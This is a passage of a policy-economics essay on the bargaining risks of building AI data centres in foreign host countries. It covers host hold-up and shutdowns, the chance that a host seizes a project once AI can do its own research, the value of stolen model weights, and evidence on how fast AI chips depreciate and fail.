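A host has many ways to improve its terms once the centre is running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues listed requirements to work with local partners, store data locally and share knowledge. A government could also reserve some computing time for its own universities and ministries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) added that even close allies may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

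Many of these demands have ordinary reasons, so an investor cannot always tell hold-up from normal government. Saudi Arabia charges less for electricity than it costs to generate. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, pointed out that the state can absorb the difference while data centres use 1 per cent of the country's power. In one high-growth scenario they use 11.6 per cent by 2030, and the government might then have to pass more of the cost on to operators. Some American governors have also responded to public opposition by turning to new taxes on data centres' energy use.

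Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates for a 100-megawatt American data centre, worth about $10 billion over its life, indicate how much a host could take in these ways.

| Change | Loss of value over the centre's life |
|---|---|
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening is delayed by a year | $550 million |

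The owner would lose less money if the price of electricity doubled than if opening were delayed by a year. An owner who would need an extra year to open somewhere else would therefore rather pay the higher price.

The threat to withhold future chips does little to protect the contributor here, as extending the earlier example shows. The fleet costs 150, yields 100 a year and loses 30 per cent of its value annually. Suppose the contributor also pays 50 for a site that lasts about twenty years and so loses 5 per cent a year. The chips cost it 62 a year, as before, and the site costs (0.111 + 0.05) × 50, or about 8. It therefore needs 70 a year, and will build only if it expects the host to take no more than 30 a year.

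Once the site is built, the contributor cannot recover the 50 it spent on it. It only has to decide whether to buy new chips, which is worthwhile as long as it receives at least 62. The host can therefore raise its share from 30 to 38 and still get the chips.

The contributor might threaten to end deliveries after any increase, but that would mean giving up chip purchases that still pay for themselves, and the host knows it. After an outright seizure, the contributor has no such income to protect, so its refusal to send more chips is easier to believe. A host can also spread the increase over several years so that each step is too small to be worth contesting.

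Above 38, the threat to stop buying chips works again, because new chips would no longer be profitable. If the host demanded 60 per cent, the contributor would run the existing chips until they wore out and buy no more. The host's share of that shrinking output would be worth 60/0.37, or about 162, compared with 380 if it took 38 a year and the contributor kept replacing chips, so a patient host would stop at about 38.

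In this example, the need for new chips protects the money the contributor has yet to spend on them, but not the money already in the site. The obsolescing bargain still applies, but to about a quarter of the initial investment. The increase also differs from the drift towards the host in Thomas and Worrall's model, where the investor agrees to the later terms in advance. Here the host breaks a promise about the site, and the contributor puts up with it.

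A contributor that foresees the increase can ask for better terms at the start or let someone else own the site. Meta did the latter at Hyperion. It sold 80 per cent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl and will rent the campus under five successive four-year leases. It can give up part or all of the campus at each renewal. But the lenders wanted protection too, so if Meta leaves, the owners will put the property up for sale and Meta must make up any shortfall below a guaranteed price. An AI company that rented from a Gulf wealth fund would be free to leave only if the fund accepted the loss on an empty building.

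The ceiling of 38 also applies only to demands for money. Brookings warned that hosts could use their position to influence American decisions during a diplomatic dispute, and that the United States could not easily end this leverage because moving the data centres would be too expensive. A concession on trade or arms sales costs the AI company nothing, so the company may lobby its own government to give way.

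### What a shutdown costs the contributor

A host that controls the electricity can also switch the centre off and wait. A fleet worth 150 with a depreciation rate of 30 per cent loses 45 in a year, whether or not it is running. (Idle chips wear less, but they fall behind newer models just as fast.) In a normal year the contributor's 70 covers this loss, the return on its money and the cost of the site. In a year-long shutdown the contributor receives nothing, so it loses the full 70, including the 45 that would have covered depreciation.

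Closing a copper mine for a year does less harm than cutting off a data center's power for a year, because the ore stays in the ground and the company can sell it later. Unused computing time can't be stored, and by the time the power returns, the chips have lost much of their value and customers may have moved to other suppliers.

The host also loses from the shutdown, but less than the contributor does. If the host's share is 30, it loses 30 and the contributor loses 70. The gap may be much wider where the host mainly sells electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a 100-megawatt centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and that electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue. At those rates, a three-month shutdown would cost the operator nearly $600 million in sales and the power company less than $30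 million.

This $600 million is more than the $441 million the operator would lose if electricity cost twice as much for the whole life of the centre, so an operator that expected a three-month shutdown would do better to accept the higher price. The comparison is rough, because the revenue figure is before tax and among the least certain parts of the model, but it suggests how a host could enforce a gradual increase without shutting the centre down.

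The table also shows how much the owner's position worsens on the day the chips arrive. Before then, a year's delay costs about $550 million, because the owner usually buys the chips at the end of construction. Afterwards, three months without power costs about the same.

The Gulf has already had long shutdowns, though they were caused by an enemy rather than a host. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reported in July that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. Governments have also kept foreign technology companies offline to win disputes. Nigeria suspended Twitter in 2021 and, according to the World Bank, lifted the ban seven months later, when the company had largely agreed to its demands. Twitter lost access to users but had no chips at stake. The fleet in the example would lose about 19 per cent of its value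 over seven months.

On-site gas turbines offer only partial protection, because the host can usually control their fuel and permits too. Contracts may also give the host an acceptable excuse to cut the power. Grid operators can connect data centres sooner if the centres agree to use less electricity when demand peaks, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommended more such arrangements. They cited an International Energy Agency estimate that reducing demand 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, would make room for 110 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States and the European Union. A contract that states such a limit would at least make it obvious when a host had gone beyond ordinary grid management.

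A shutdown becomes less of a threat as the chips age. If nobody replaces them, the fleet worth 150 is worth only 51 after three years, and another year without power would destroy 15 of value instead of 45. In Vernon's account, the host's power grows steadily after the investment. But in a data centre that replaces its chips all at once, the host's power should peak just after each delivery and fall until the next one, so a patient contributor can wait until the end of the cycle to renegotiate.

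### Whether the next chips can go elsewhere

Those who think contributors are safe reply that the host needs the next delivery more than the contributor needs the site. A powered building earns little without chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues noted that AI systems in a local data centre fall behind unless their provider keeps updating them. The World Bank also considered a company's threat to withdraw credible, because switching suppliers is expensive for everyone who has built on that company's technology.

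Many countries want to host the next chips. Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity, and India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators. GZERO Media (2026) reported that Costa Rica, which generates 98 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources, hopes to attract companies that want a smaller carbon footprint. The World Bank worried that this competition would drain public budgets in developing countries. The competition also gives companies alternatives if a host demands too much.

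Moving still costs money. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a second 200-megawatt site with its power connection would cost $2.6 billion, before any chips. In the running example, another site would cost the contributor 8 a year, exactly what the first host gains by raising its share from 30 to 38. The contributor would therefore be no better off moving, even if a second host offered the original terms. The price of a replacement site limits the host's demands to roughly the same level as the contributor's refusal to buy more chips does.

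Building elsewhere also takes time, although less than the slowest countries' figures suggest. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company that replaces its chips every four years could start building elsewhere halfway through the cycle and send the next fleet there without delay. That would not help in a sudden dispute over this month's electricity, but it would limit what the host could demand in the long run. A large cloud company with spare room at several sites could react much sooner.

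The threat to move weakens when good sites are scarce, and each new site that opponents block makes existing ones more valuable and their hosts harder to leave. In July 2026 New York became the first American state to impose a moratorium on new data centres, and local opposition had led to the cancellation of projects worth at least $85 billion over three years, according to Quaglione (2026), in *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*. The World Bank cited a larger figure, $156 billion, for American projects blocked or delayed in 2025 alone, but some of those may still go ahead. Generating power on site would not easily relieve the shortage, because GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold everything it can produce through 2028.

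Scarcity also undermines the claim that an empty building earns little. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power available for AI chips will find customers, "whatever the power costs". If so, a host that drives out one tenant may soon find another with its own chips, particularly in the UAE, where the United States lifted most of its restrictions on chip exports in July 2026.

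The host would be taking a bigger step if it ran the centre itself. Richardson and colleagues advised governments to check whether their own data centre projects tend to succeed, because regulatory delays and weak demand often derail them. A host without a record of success needs a foreign operator, and the next operator will want to know why the last one left. The new operator can protect itself by asking for a higher return or leaving the host to pay for the building. If it still comes, the first company's refusal to send more chips will have done the host very little harm.

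## The case that one seizure could end the need for partners

So far, contributors' main protection has been that a host that seizes a project will still need new chips and models. Advances in AI might remove that need. If a model became good enough at AI research, whoever held it could use it to develop its successors. A host that seized such a model, along with enough chips to run it, would lose little when its former partners stopped delivering.

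This is a version of the last-period problem, in which cooperation sustained by future rewards fails once a party expects to stop needing its partner. Paying a builder in advance is riskier when he is about to retire, because he no longer depends on customers' recommendations. Similarly, the host country in Thomas and Worrall's model keeps its agreement only because a seizure would cost it the investor's future payments. If the host can earn as much alone, the loss of those payments doesn't deter it from seizing the investment.

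Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes this danger. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) more strictly than some do, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can, more cheaply than human experts. The note describes a project in which the United States and eight allies build AGI together, and it calls for safeguards in case the United States "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI".

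The argument depends on the word "after". Before AGI exists, the United States would want its allies' money, researchers and chip-making equipment. An AGI that met Forethought's definition could do the researchers' work and probably earn more than the allies had been contributing. Replacing the equipment would take longer because it would require building new factories.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gave a different reason for seizure. Defence contractors have mostly avoided nationalisation by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. An AGI company might be more vulnerable, because it could make enormous profits, become central to national security and employ few people. Bostrom also worried that a host might seize a shared project's assets once the stakes became high. This resembles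 Duncan's copper booms, in which the host broke its contract once the prize had grown large enough. But after a boom, the host needs its partners again when prices fall, whereas a self-sufficient host would not.

### How likely self-sufficiency has to be

The earlier chip example shows how small a chance of self-sufficiency is enough to upset an agreement. The fleet yields 100 a year, the host's discount factor is 0.9, and a host that seizes the fleet and runs it down gets 270. If the host could instead keep output at 100 for ever without its partners, seizure would be worth 100/0.1, or 1,000. Let q be the probability that seizure brings permanent self-sufficiency. Seizure is then worth

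1,000q + 270(1 − q).

A host with a 35 per cent share gets 350 from honouring the agreement. Seizure is worth more than that when q exceeds (350 − 270)/(1,000 − 270), or about 11 per cent. The agreement therefore fails if the host sees a one-in-eight chance of managing alone, even though its share is well above the 27 per cent minimum.

The contributor can offer the host a larger share, but at a price of 150 it can afford to give at most 38 per cent. Each percentage-point increase in q raises the minimum host share by about 0.73 points, so a larger share deters seizure only until q reaches about 15 per cent.

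The figure of 1,000 holds only if the host can replace worn-out chips for free. If it has to buy them at the original price, it spends 45 a year and keeps 55, so self-sufficiency is worth 550 and the threshold for q rises from 11 to 29 per cent. A host that can do its own research but has to buy chips is much less dangerous to its partners than one that needs no outside suppliers.

Delay makes less difference. If the host needs five years to become self-sufficient and the seized fleet runs down in the meantime, success is worth about 834 instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises only from 11 to 14 per cent. A patient government might accept several poor years in return for permanent independence.

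In all these cases q is the host's own estimate. A government that overestimated what AI could do might seize a project it could not sustain. The seizure would be a mistake, but the contributor would still lose its chips.

### When nobody knows the date

If both sides knew the year in which the host would become self-sufficient, the agreement could unravel backwards from that year, just as a series of instalments does when both sides know which one is the last. An uncertain date is less destructive. Pitchford and Snyder proved that investment can begin as long as the chance of a breakdown after each round stays below a limit. If g is the net gain from the first unit of investment, the limit is

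g/(1 + g).

For instance, if the first unit costs 1 and is worth 3 to the buyer, g is 2 and the limit is 67 per cent. But their breakdown is an accident that both sides observe and neither chooses. A breakthrough in a shared AI project would benefit the host, which might learn of it first.

The chip example can include such a breakthrough. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the project's newest model lets the host continue alone, and that the host will seize the project when this happens. If it seizes earlier, it gets only the 270 from running down the fleet and never reaches the breakthrough. With a share s of the output until then, waiting is worth

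(100s + 0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95).

Even if s is zero, this comes to 310, so the host would rather wait than seize the project early. The contributor now needs about 70 of every 100 produced, up from 62, to make up for the risk of losing everything, so it can still give the host 30 per cent. The partnership continues until the breakthrough, and is impossible from the start only if the yearly chance of a breakthrough is above about 19 per cent.

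A host's record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it will do after a breakthrough, because a host that plans to eventually seize the project has a strong reason to cooperate until then. A company can charge for this risk in advance, as the contributor in the example does. A government that joined to avoid being left without AGI could not be compensated this way, because higher early earnings would not make up for losing access at the end. Forethought makes the related point that countries might demand a role because those left out risk "total disempowerment".

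### Whether AI can replace the partners' research

The value of q depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as systems "capable of fully building their own successors", and says that securing them would then become much more important. AI companies have not reached that point, but AI already does a large part of their research.

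OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, finished research tasks without human help. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

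People still decided what to work on. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited humans with the ideas the study sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. They gave AI more credit for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, saying that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for its initial training. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. A host whose foreign researchers had all gone home would lose far more than that.

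Anthropic used a different measure. By August 2026 its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, weighted by the time the work would take humans. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

Finishing tasks is useful only if it speeds up progress, and there is some evidence that it does. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance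 accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The rate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

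### Choosing experiments

A host that seized a project would need to decide which experiments were worth running as well as carry them out. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability. They gave each model a research problem, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and let it propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. The model could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours.

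Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. For each of eight problems, the researchers compared the chip time a model needed to match the best human score against the best human attempt. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, with a likely range of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

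This efficiency could partly replace the chips that a contributor refused to send, because a researcher who chooses experiments twice as well needs half the chip time for the same result. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, regardless of the chip time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

People still did several parts of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and supplied a quick, reliable way to score each answer. When they withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. The strongest human experts were also better at telling real improvements from chance. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller gain, while the model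 Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new method. Most used or combined known methods. The human experts did not invent anything in 40 hours of chip time either. The test therefore contains no example of the kind of discovery that a host might need to stay near the frontier for many years, and it doesn't show that people are better than models at invention.

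All this evidence comes from organisations that still had their staff, their suppliers and a steady flow of new equipment. AI could double the speed of Anthropic's research and still be unable to continue it alone, just as a power tool can double a carpenter's output but cannot build a house. That comparison becomes less reassuring the faster the tasks left to researchers shrink.

A host that received no more chips would depend on improving its software. If its fleet lost 30 per cent of its output each year, better software would have to get at least 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much from each remaining chip every year to hold output steady. Some forecasters expect far more. Jaffe and Sherburn mention models of a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving its own software and capabilities rise rapidly with a fixed number of chips. When they put their results into an existing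 forecast, the AI Futures Model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that results from one chip carry over to research on a far larger scale.

Software cannot stop chips from eventually failing, however. A fleet that physically lost 30 per cent of its chips each year would have 3 per cent left after ten years. A host that is self-sufficient in research can therefore have several good years without new chips, but to remain self-sufficient permanently it also needs a source of hardware.

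### What a copy of the weights gives the host

A host government can return a mine after a dispute, but the developer cannot verify that the government has given up copied model weights, because deleting one copy does not prove that no others exist. Once a government has had a readable copy, the developer has to assume it will always have one.

A theft of weights makes a later settlement harder than an ordinary seizure does. Both sides may gain by resuming their partnership after an ordinary seizure, but a settlement cannot restore the developer's exclusive use of a stolen model, even if it restores the building and chips. The developer therefore has less to gain by returning and more reason to fear that its next model will also be stolen.

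The weights alone do not give the host everything the developer had. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes "open weights", which anyone can download and run, from "open source", which also includes the training data and code needed to reproduce or study a model. Companies seldom release fully open-source models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Someone who steals a closed model from a server that only answers customers' questions is in about the same position as someone who downloads open weights. They have a working model but not the method that produced it.

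The host would also need chips to run the model and people who knew how to train its successor. Proponents of the last-period argument can reply that the host can use the stolen model to write training code, plan experiments and advise its own engineers, whereas a mine shaft cannot help anyone dig the next one. The better the model is at research, the less the host's lack of training methods and experienced staff matters.

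Those AI researchers would run on the same chips that the host needed for everything else. Each day, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each human researcher, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI at list prices. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use almost $900 million of AI a year. A host with no new deliveries would have to choose among running agents, training the next model and selling computing time, so replacing the departed staff with agents would reduce the output that made the seizure attractive.

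### How soon a seized model falls behind

Leading developers now replace their best models every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and at least three more models by the end of November 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra). That is about one new model every four months. Chinese developers of open-weight models have kept a similar pace. Zhipu, for example, released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, according to Lambert's timeline.

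A stolen model also has to compete with models anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimated the gap between closed and open models at 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's average of four. A government that stole a leading public model in December 2026 would therefore have had a better model than the free ones for only three or four months.

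A host could gain more by seizing a research centre, since developers also have unreleased models. OpenAI's mathematical results in October 2026, for example, came from an internal model. Raschka's comparison covers only models on the market, so it probably understates the lead a host could capture at a research centre.

Competition from open models also limits what a host could charge for use of a seized model. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the leading closed model on a capability index and cost 60 per cent as much.

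If prices kept falling, a frozen model would soon earn very little. Suppose, for illustration, that the host could sell its services for 100 in the first year, and that the price then fell by 90% a year while the quantity sold stayed the same. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream of income would be worth 100/(1 − 0.9 × 0.1), or about 110, of which 100 would come from the first year.

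The price of a model's work can fall without the model becoming less useful, though. An overtaken model that could translate court documents or find faults in a power grid on the day of the seizure can still do so five years later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models but could do many of the same coding and agent tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualized revenue to more than $65 billion.

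How much the host loses by falling behind therefore depends on what it wants. A government that wants better public services could be content with an old model for a long time. One that wants to sell AI abroad needs a model that customers prefer to the alternatives, and one that wants a military advantage needs to be ahead of its rivals. For exports and military advantage, a seizure is useful only briefly unless it leads to further progress.

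Open-weight models make stealing weights less worthwhile, since a similar model will soon be free. But they also weaken the contributor's threat to withhold new models, because a host that loses access to closed models can run open ones on the chips it has seized. The host would then stay a few months behind the frontier instead of falling further back every year, so most of the contributor's protection has to come from chips.

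The host cannot be sure that this free supply will continue. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. Companies publish weights for their own reasons, and a company that came close to recursive self-improvement might keep its weights private.

### Whether faster progress makes seizure more tempting

Faster progress makes a failed seizure worse for the host, because it misses everything its partners would have brought. But faster progress may also make a seizure more likely to succeed, because better AI is more able to do research without the partners.

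The chip example can show the size of the first effect. Suppose the partnership's output grows each year, and a host that seized the fleet and became self-sufficient could match that growth, while one that seized it and failed to become self-sufficient would still get only 270. The host's share is still 35 per cent.

| Yearly growth in output | Value of the agreement to the host | Value of a successful seizure | Seizure pays if q is above |
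|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 350 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 5% | 636 | 1,818 | 24% |
| 8% | 1,250 | 3,571 | 30% |

Growth protects the contributor by raising the chance of success the host needs before it prefers to seize, but this threshold never rises above the host's share of the output. When progress is so fast that the 270 hardly matters, the host is choosing between a certain 35 per cent of the output and a chance q of getting all of it, so it will prefer to seize if q is greater than 35 per cent.

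The same limit applies when seized assets lose value faster. If the fleet became worthless after one year, a failed seizure would bring 100 instead of 270, and the threshold for q in an economy without growth would be 28 per cent. Quick obsolescence protects well against a host that has no prospect of managing alone, but only weakly against one that thinks it has an even chance of doing so.

So the argument depends on whether q will rise above the host's share. OpenAI's task figures doubled in seven months, and the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured doubles in three, so the part of q that depends on research could rise quickly. There is no reason to expect the part that depends on hardware to rise as quickly. With replacement chips at full price, even a host that was certain to master the research would gain 550 from seizure, compared with 380 from the contributor's best offer, and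 it would gain the 550 only if someone would sell it the chips.

Faster progress also makes a lead of a given number of months a larger advantage. Mozilla calculated that a gap of 4.4 months between closed and open models means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. If AI improved twice as fast and the gap in months stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks three times as long. A host that seized the leading model would therefore gain a larger advantage over its rivals, but would keep it only by advancing as fast as they did. At half their speed, it would lose a 4.4-month lead in about nine months.

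METR's 1.9-fold speed-up took place at one of several companies with models of similar ability, so a host that seized one company's project would still face rivals using AI in their research. The host could become independent of its partners without getting ahead of those rivals. A single seizure is most likely to be decisive if the project is already far ahead of all others. Forethought wants its international project to have such a lead so that the members can slow down when development becomes dangerous.

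The contributors' need for the host can end as well. If a new model can run the research from anywhere, the company that holds the weights and employs the researchers may be the first to decide that it no longer needs a particular site, or that it can offer the host much less. The host would then be left with a building, a power connection and the chips already there. A host that expects this has a reason to act before its partners do, even if it would prefer to continue the partnership.

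Both sides can affect q by choosing where to put data centres, researchers and weights. A data centre in the Gulf that only runs models for customers, while the developer's researchers work in California, does little to help its host build a successor, and even less if the host cannot read the weights. The host has a much better chance of carrying on alone if the project trains its newest models there, its researchers live nearby and its methods are stored on local machines. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres and weights across several countries for this reason, and Forethought would split encrypted weights among the members. Keeping the research outside the host country makes a seizure less likely to succeed, but it also deprives the host of the skills and jobs that may have persuaded it to join.

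## How quickly AI chips lose their value

The 30 per cent depreciation rate in the chip example is an assumption. Published estimates of how long an AI chip stays useful range from one year to ten, and the minimum host share varies greatly depending on which estimate is used. Part of the disagreement arises because the word "life" is used for different things. A chip can break, its maker can stop updating its software or supplying spare parts, newer chips can do the same work with less electricity, and the price of renting or buying it can fall even though nothing is wrong with it.

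### What ageing means to a host that has seized the chips

A company has to earn back what it paid for its chips, so every kind of ageing matters to it. A host that seized the chips paid nothing for them and doesn't need to make a profit, so it can keep running them as long as their work is worth more to it than the electricity, space and staff they require.

Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) separates several values that people tend to mix up. Value in use is what a chip contributes to its owner's operations, exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today, and replacement value is what the same amount of computing would cost today. A tax office that runs fraud checks on seized chips cares about value in use, which falls mainly when chips break or their software no longer works. A government that rents the chips out loses income as rents fall, and one that sells them gets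 only the exit value.

More efficient chips matter less to a host that cannot get them. A cloud company short of power replaces working chips because new ones would earn more from the same electricity, but a host cut off from new chips has no better use for that electricity inside the data centre. Newer chips affect that host only if they lower the price of what it sells or help its rivals overtake it.

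### How often chips fail

Individual chips rarely break for good. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. Over 895 days, its engineers replaced four of the 448 A100s, a model from 2020, because they would no longer start. Over 146 days, they replaced two of the 608 H100s, from the next generation, because of memory faults. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) converted these counts to annual replacement rates of 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s.

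Six replacements are a small sample, and Delta's chips were busy only 41 to 51 per cent of the time, so its record is weak evidence about chips that run at full capacity. Zeoli also cited Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, which ran 27,756 of the older V100s at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4 per cent of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip cannot correct.

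People quote higher failure rates because large training runs stop often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of the stoppages. Those 220 amount to about nine a year for every 100 chips, which people often call a 9 per cent failure rate. But, as Zeoli pointed out, Meta was counting interruptions, and many of these end with a restart on the same chip. According to two reports cited in *Leto* (2026), a restart was enough for 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs.

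Interruptions become more frequent as a cluster grows, because thousands of chips work in step and one fault can stop them all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which is one failure per chip every 5.7 years.

### Repairs, parts and software support

A host may have more trouble replacing the people and companies that repair the machines. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If nobody repaired anything, a fleet failing at those rates would shrink by 22 to 46 per cent in a year. That is a worst case, since a host could fix some faults itself and strip broken machines for parts.

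Failure rates also depend heavily on engineers' experience. The engineers who built a cluster of several thousand GPUs for the BlueLM language model cut its daily failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by tracking down recurring faults and keeping machines with a history of trouble out of large jobs (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, 2025). Even at Delta, which had skilled staff on hand, one memory error put a group of chips out of service for 19 hours. A host whose foreign engineers had left might lose much of its computing time to faults that those engineers would have fixed quickly.

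Software support tends to last longer. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, the software programmers use to run work on its chips, eight years after the V100 launched. Microsoft's Azure cloud retired the V100 at the same age, and Google's cloud kept the older P100 for nine years. According to Zeoli, none of these chips were dropped because they had stopped working. On the same schedule, support for the H100, which came out in 2022, would end around 2030. Old software would still run on it after that, but Nvidia would no longer fix faults or make new features work on it.

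### The dispute over useful life

Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimated in *Lifespan of AI Chips* (October 2025) that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, while their owners spread the cost over five or six. He quoted an unnamed Google architect, who thought that chips running at 60 to 70 per cent utilisation last one or two years, and three at most. He also argued that three-year-old chips are obsolete even if they still work, because Nvidia's Blackwell systems answer users' requests four to five times faster than the H100. Barclays, he noted, was cutting its earnings forecasts for AI firms by up to 10 per cent to allow for faster depreciation.

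The quality of this evidence varies widely. Zeoli traced the architect's estimate to a single post from 2024. The failure records contradict that estimate, as does an October 2025 statement by Alphabet's head of infrastructure that the company's own AI chips were running at full utilisation after seven or eight years. Barclays made a forecast about accounts and didn't measure how long chips last. The comparison with Blackwell is more persuasive, because a chip that works perfectly can still lose its customers. Kshirsagar himself invited corrections.

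Large cloud companies, however, now spread the cost of servers over five or six years, up from three or four, according to Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Alphabet and Microsoft went from three years in 2020 to six, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). Amazon moved from three to four years in 2020 and to six by 2024. In early 2025 it returned to five years for some equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development, and took charges of about $920 million on equipment it was retiring early. In the same months Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

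The investor Michael Burry called such extensions a common fraud and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper was not persuaded. Under accounting rules, useful life is how long the company itself expects to use the equipment, so two honest companies with different replacement plans can report different lives for the same chip. A company that exaggerates the useful life will also have to explain a loss when it retires the equipment early.

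A chip's accounting life is a poor guide to how much a host could gain by seizing it. A company may scrap a working chip after five years to free its power supply for a better one, but a host without a better one would keep it. Loan terms are a better guide to market value, because lenders lose money if their collateral depreciates too quickly. According to Zeoli, borrowers usually repay GPU-backed loans over three to five years.

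The two sides may be describing different uses of the same chip. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader puts a chip's useful life at 18 to 24 months for training models, followed by another five years for inference, which means running finished models for users. Seized chips would therefore be useful to a host for much less time if it wanted to train frontier models than if it wanted to run models for its hospitals.

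### Nvidia's reply about the second-hand market

When asked about chip lifetimes, an Nvidia spokesperson pointed to the secondary market. Chips that no longer suit frontier training go to inference and then to general scientific computing. If each group of buyers pays a decent price for the previous group's chips, a five- or six-year life is reasonable even if a chip spends only a year or two in frontier training.

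Kshirsagar accepted the logic and tested it in a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He doubted that there were enough buyers for old chips, since Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year and most businesses rent their computing. He also expected new supply to push down the prices of old chips, much as Tesla's price cuts on new cars had made used ones lose 25 to 30 per cent a year. In December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, which he took to be little more than the cost of running them.

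That last claim looks wrong. Zeoli put the cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, including $0.05 for power, so the December rent was more than three times the running cost. Kshirsagar's point about electricity is better. A company with a fixed power supply gives up a new chip's earnings for every old chip it keeps plugged in, so it may retire chips that still cover their running costs. But this applies only if the company can get new chips.

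### Rents since 2023

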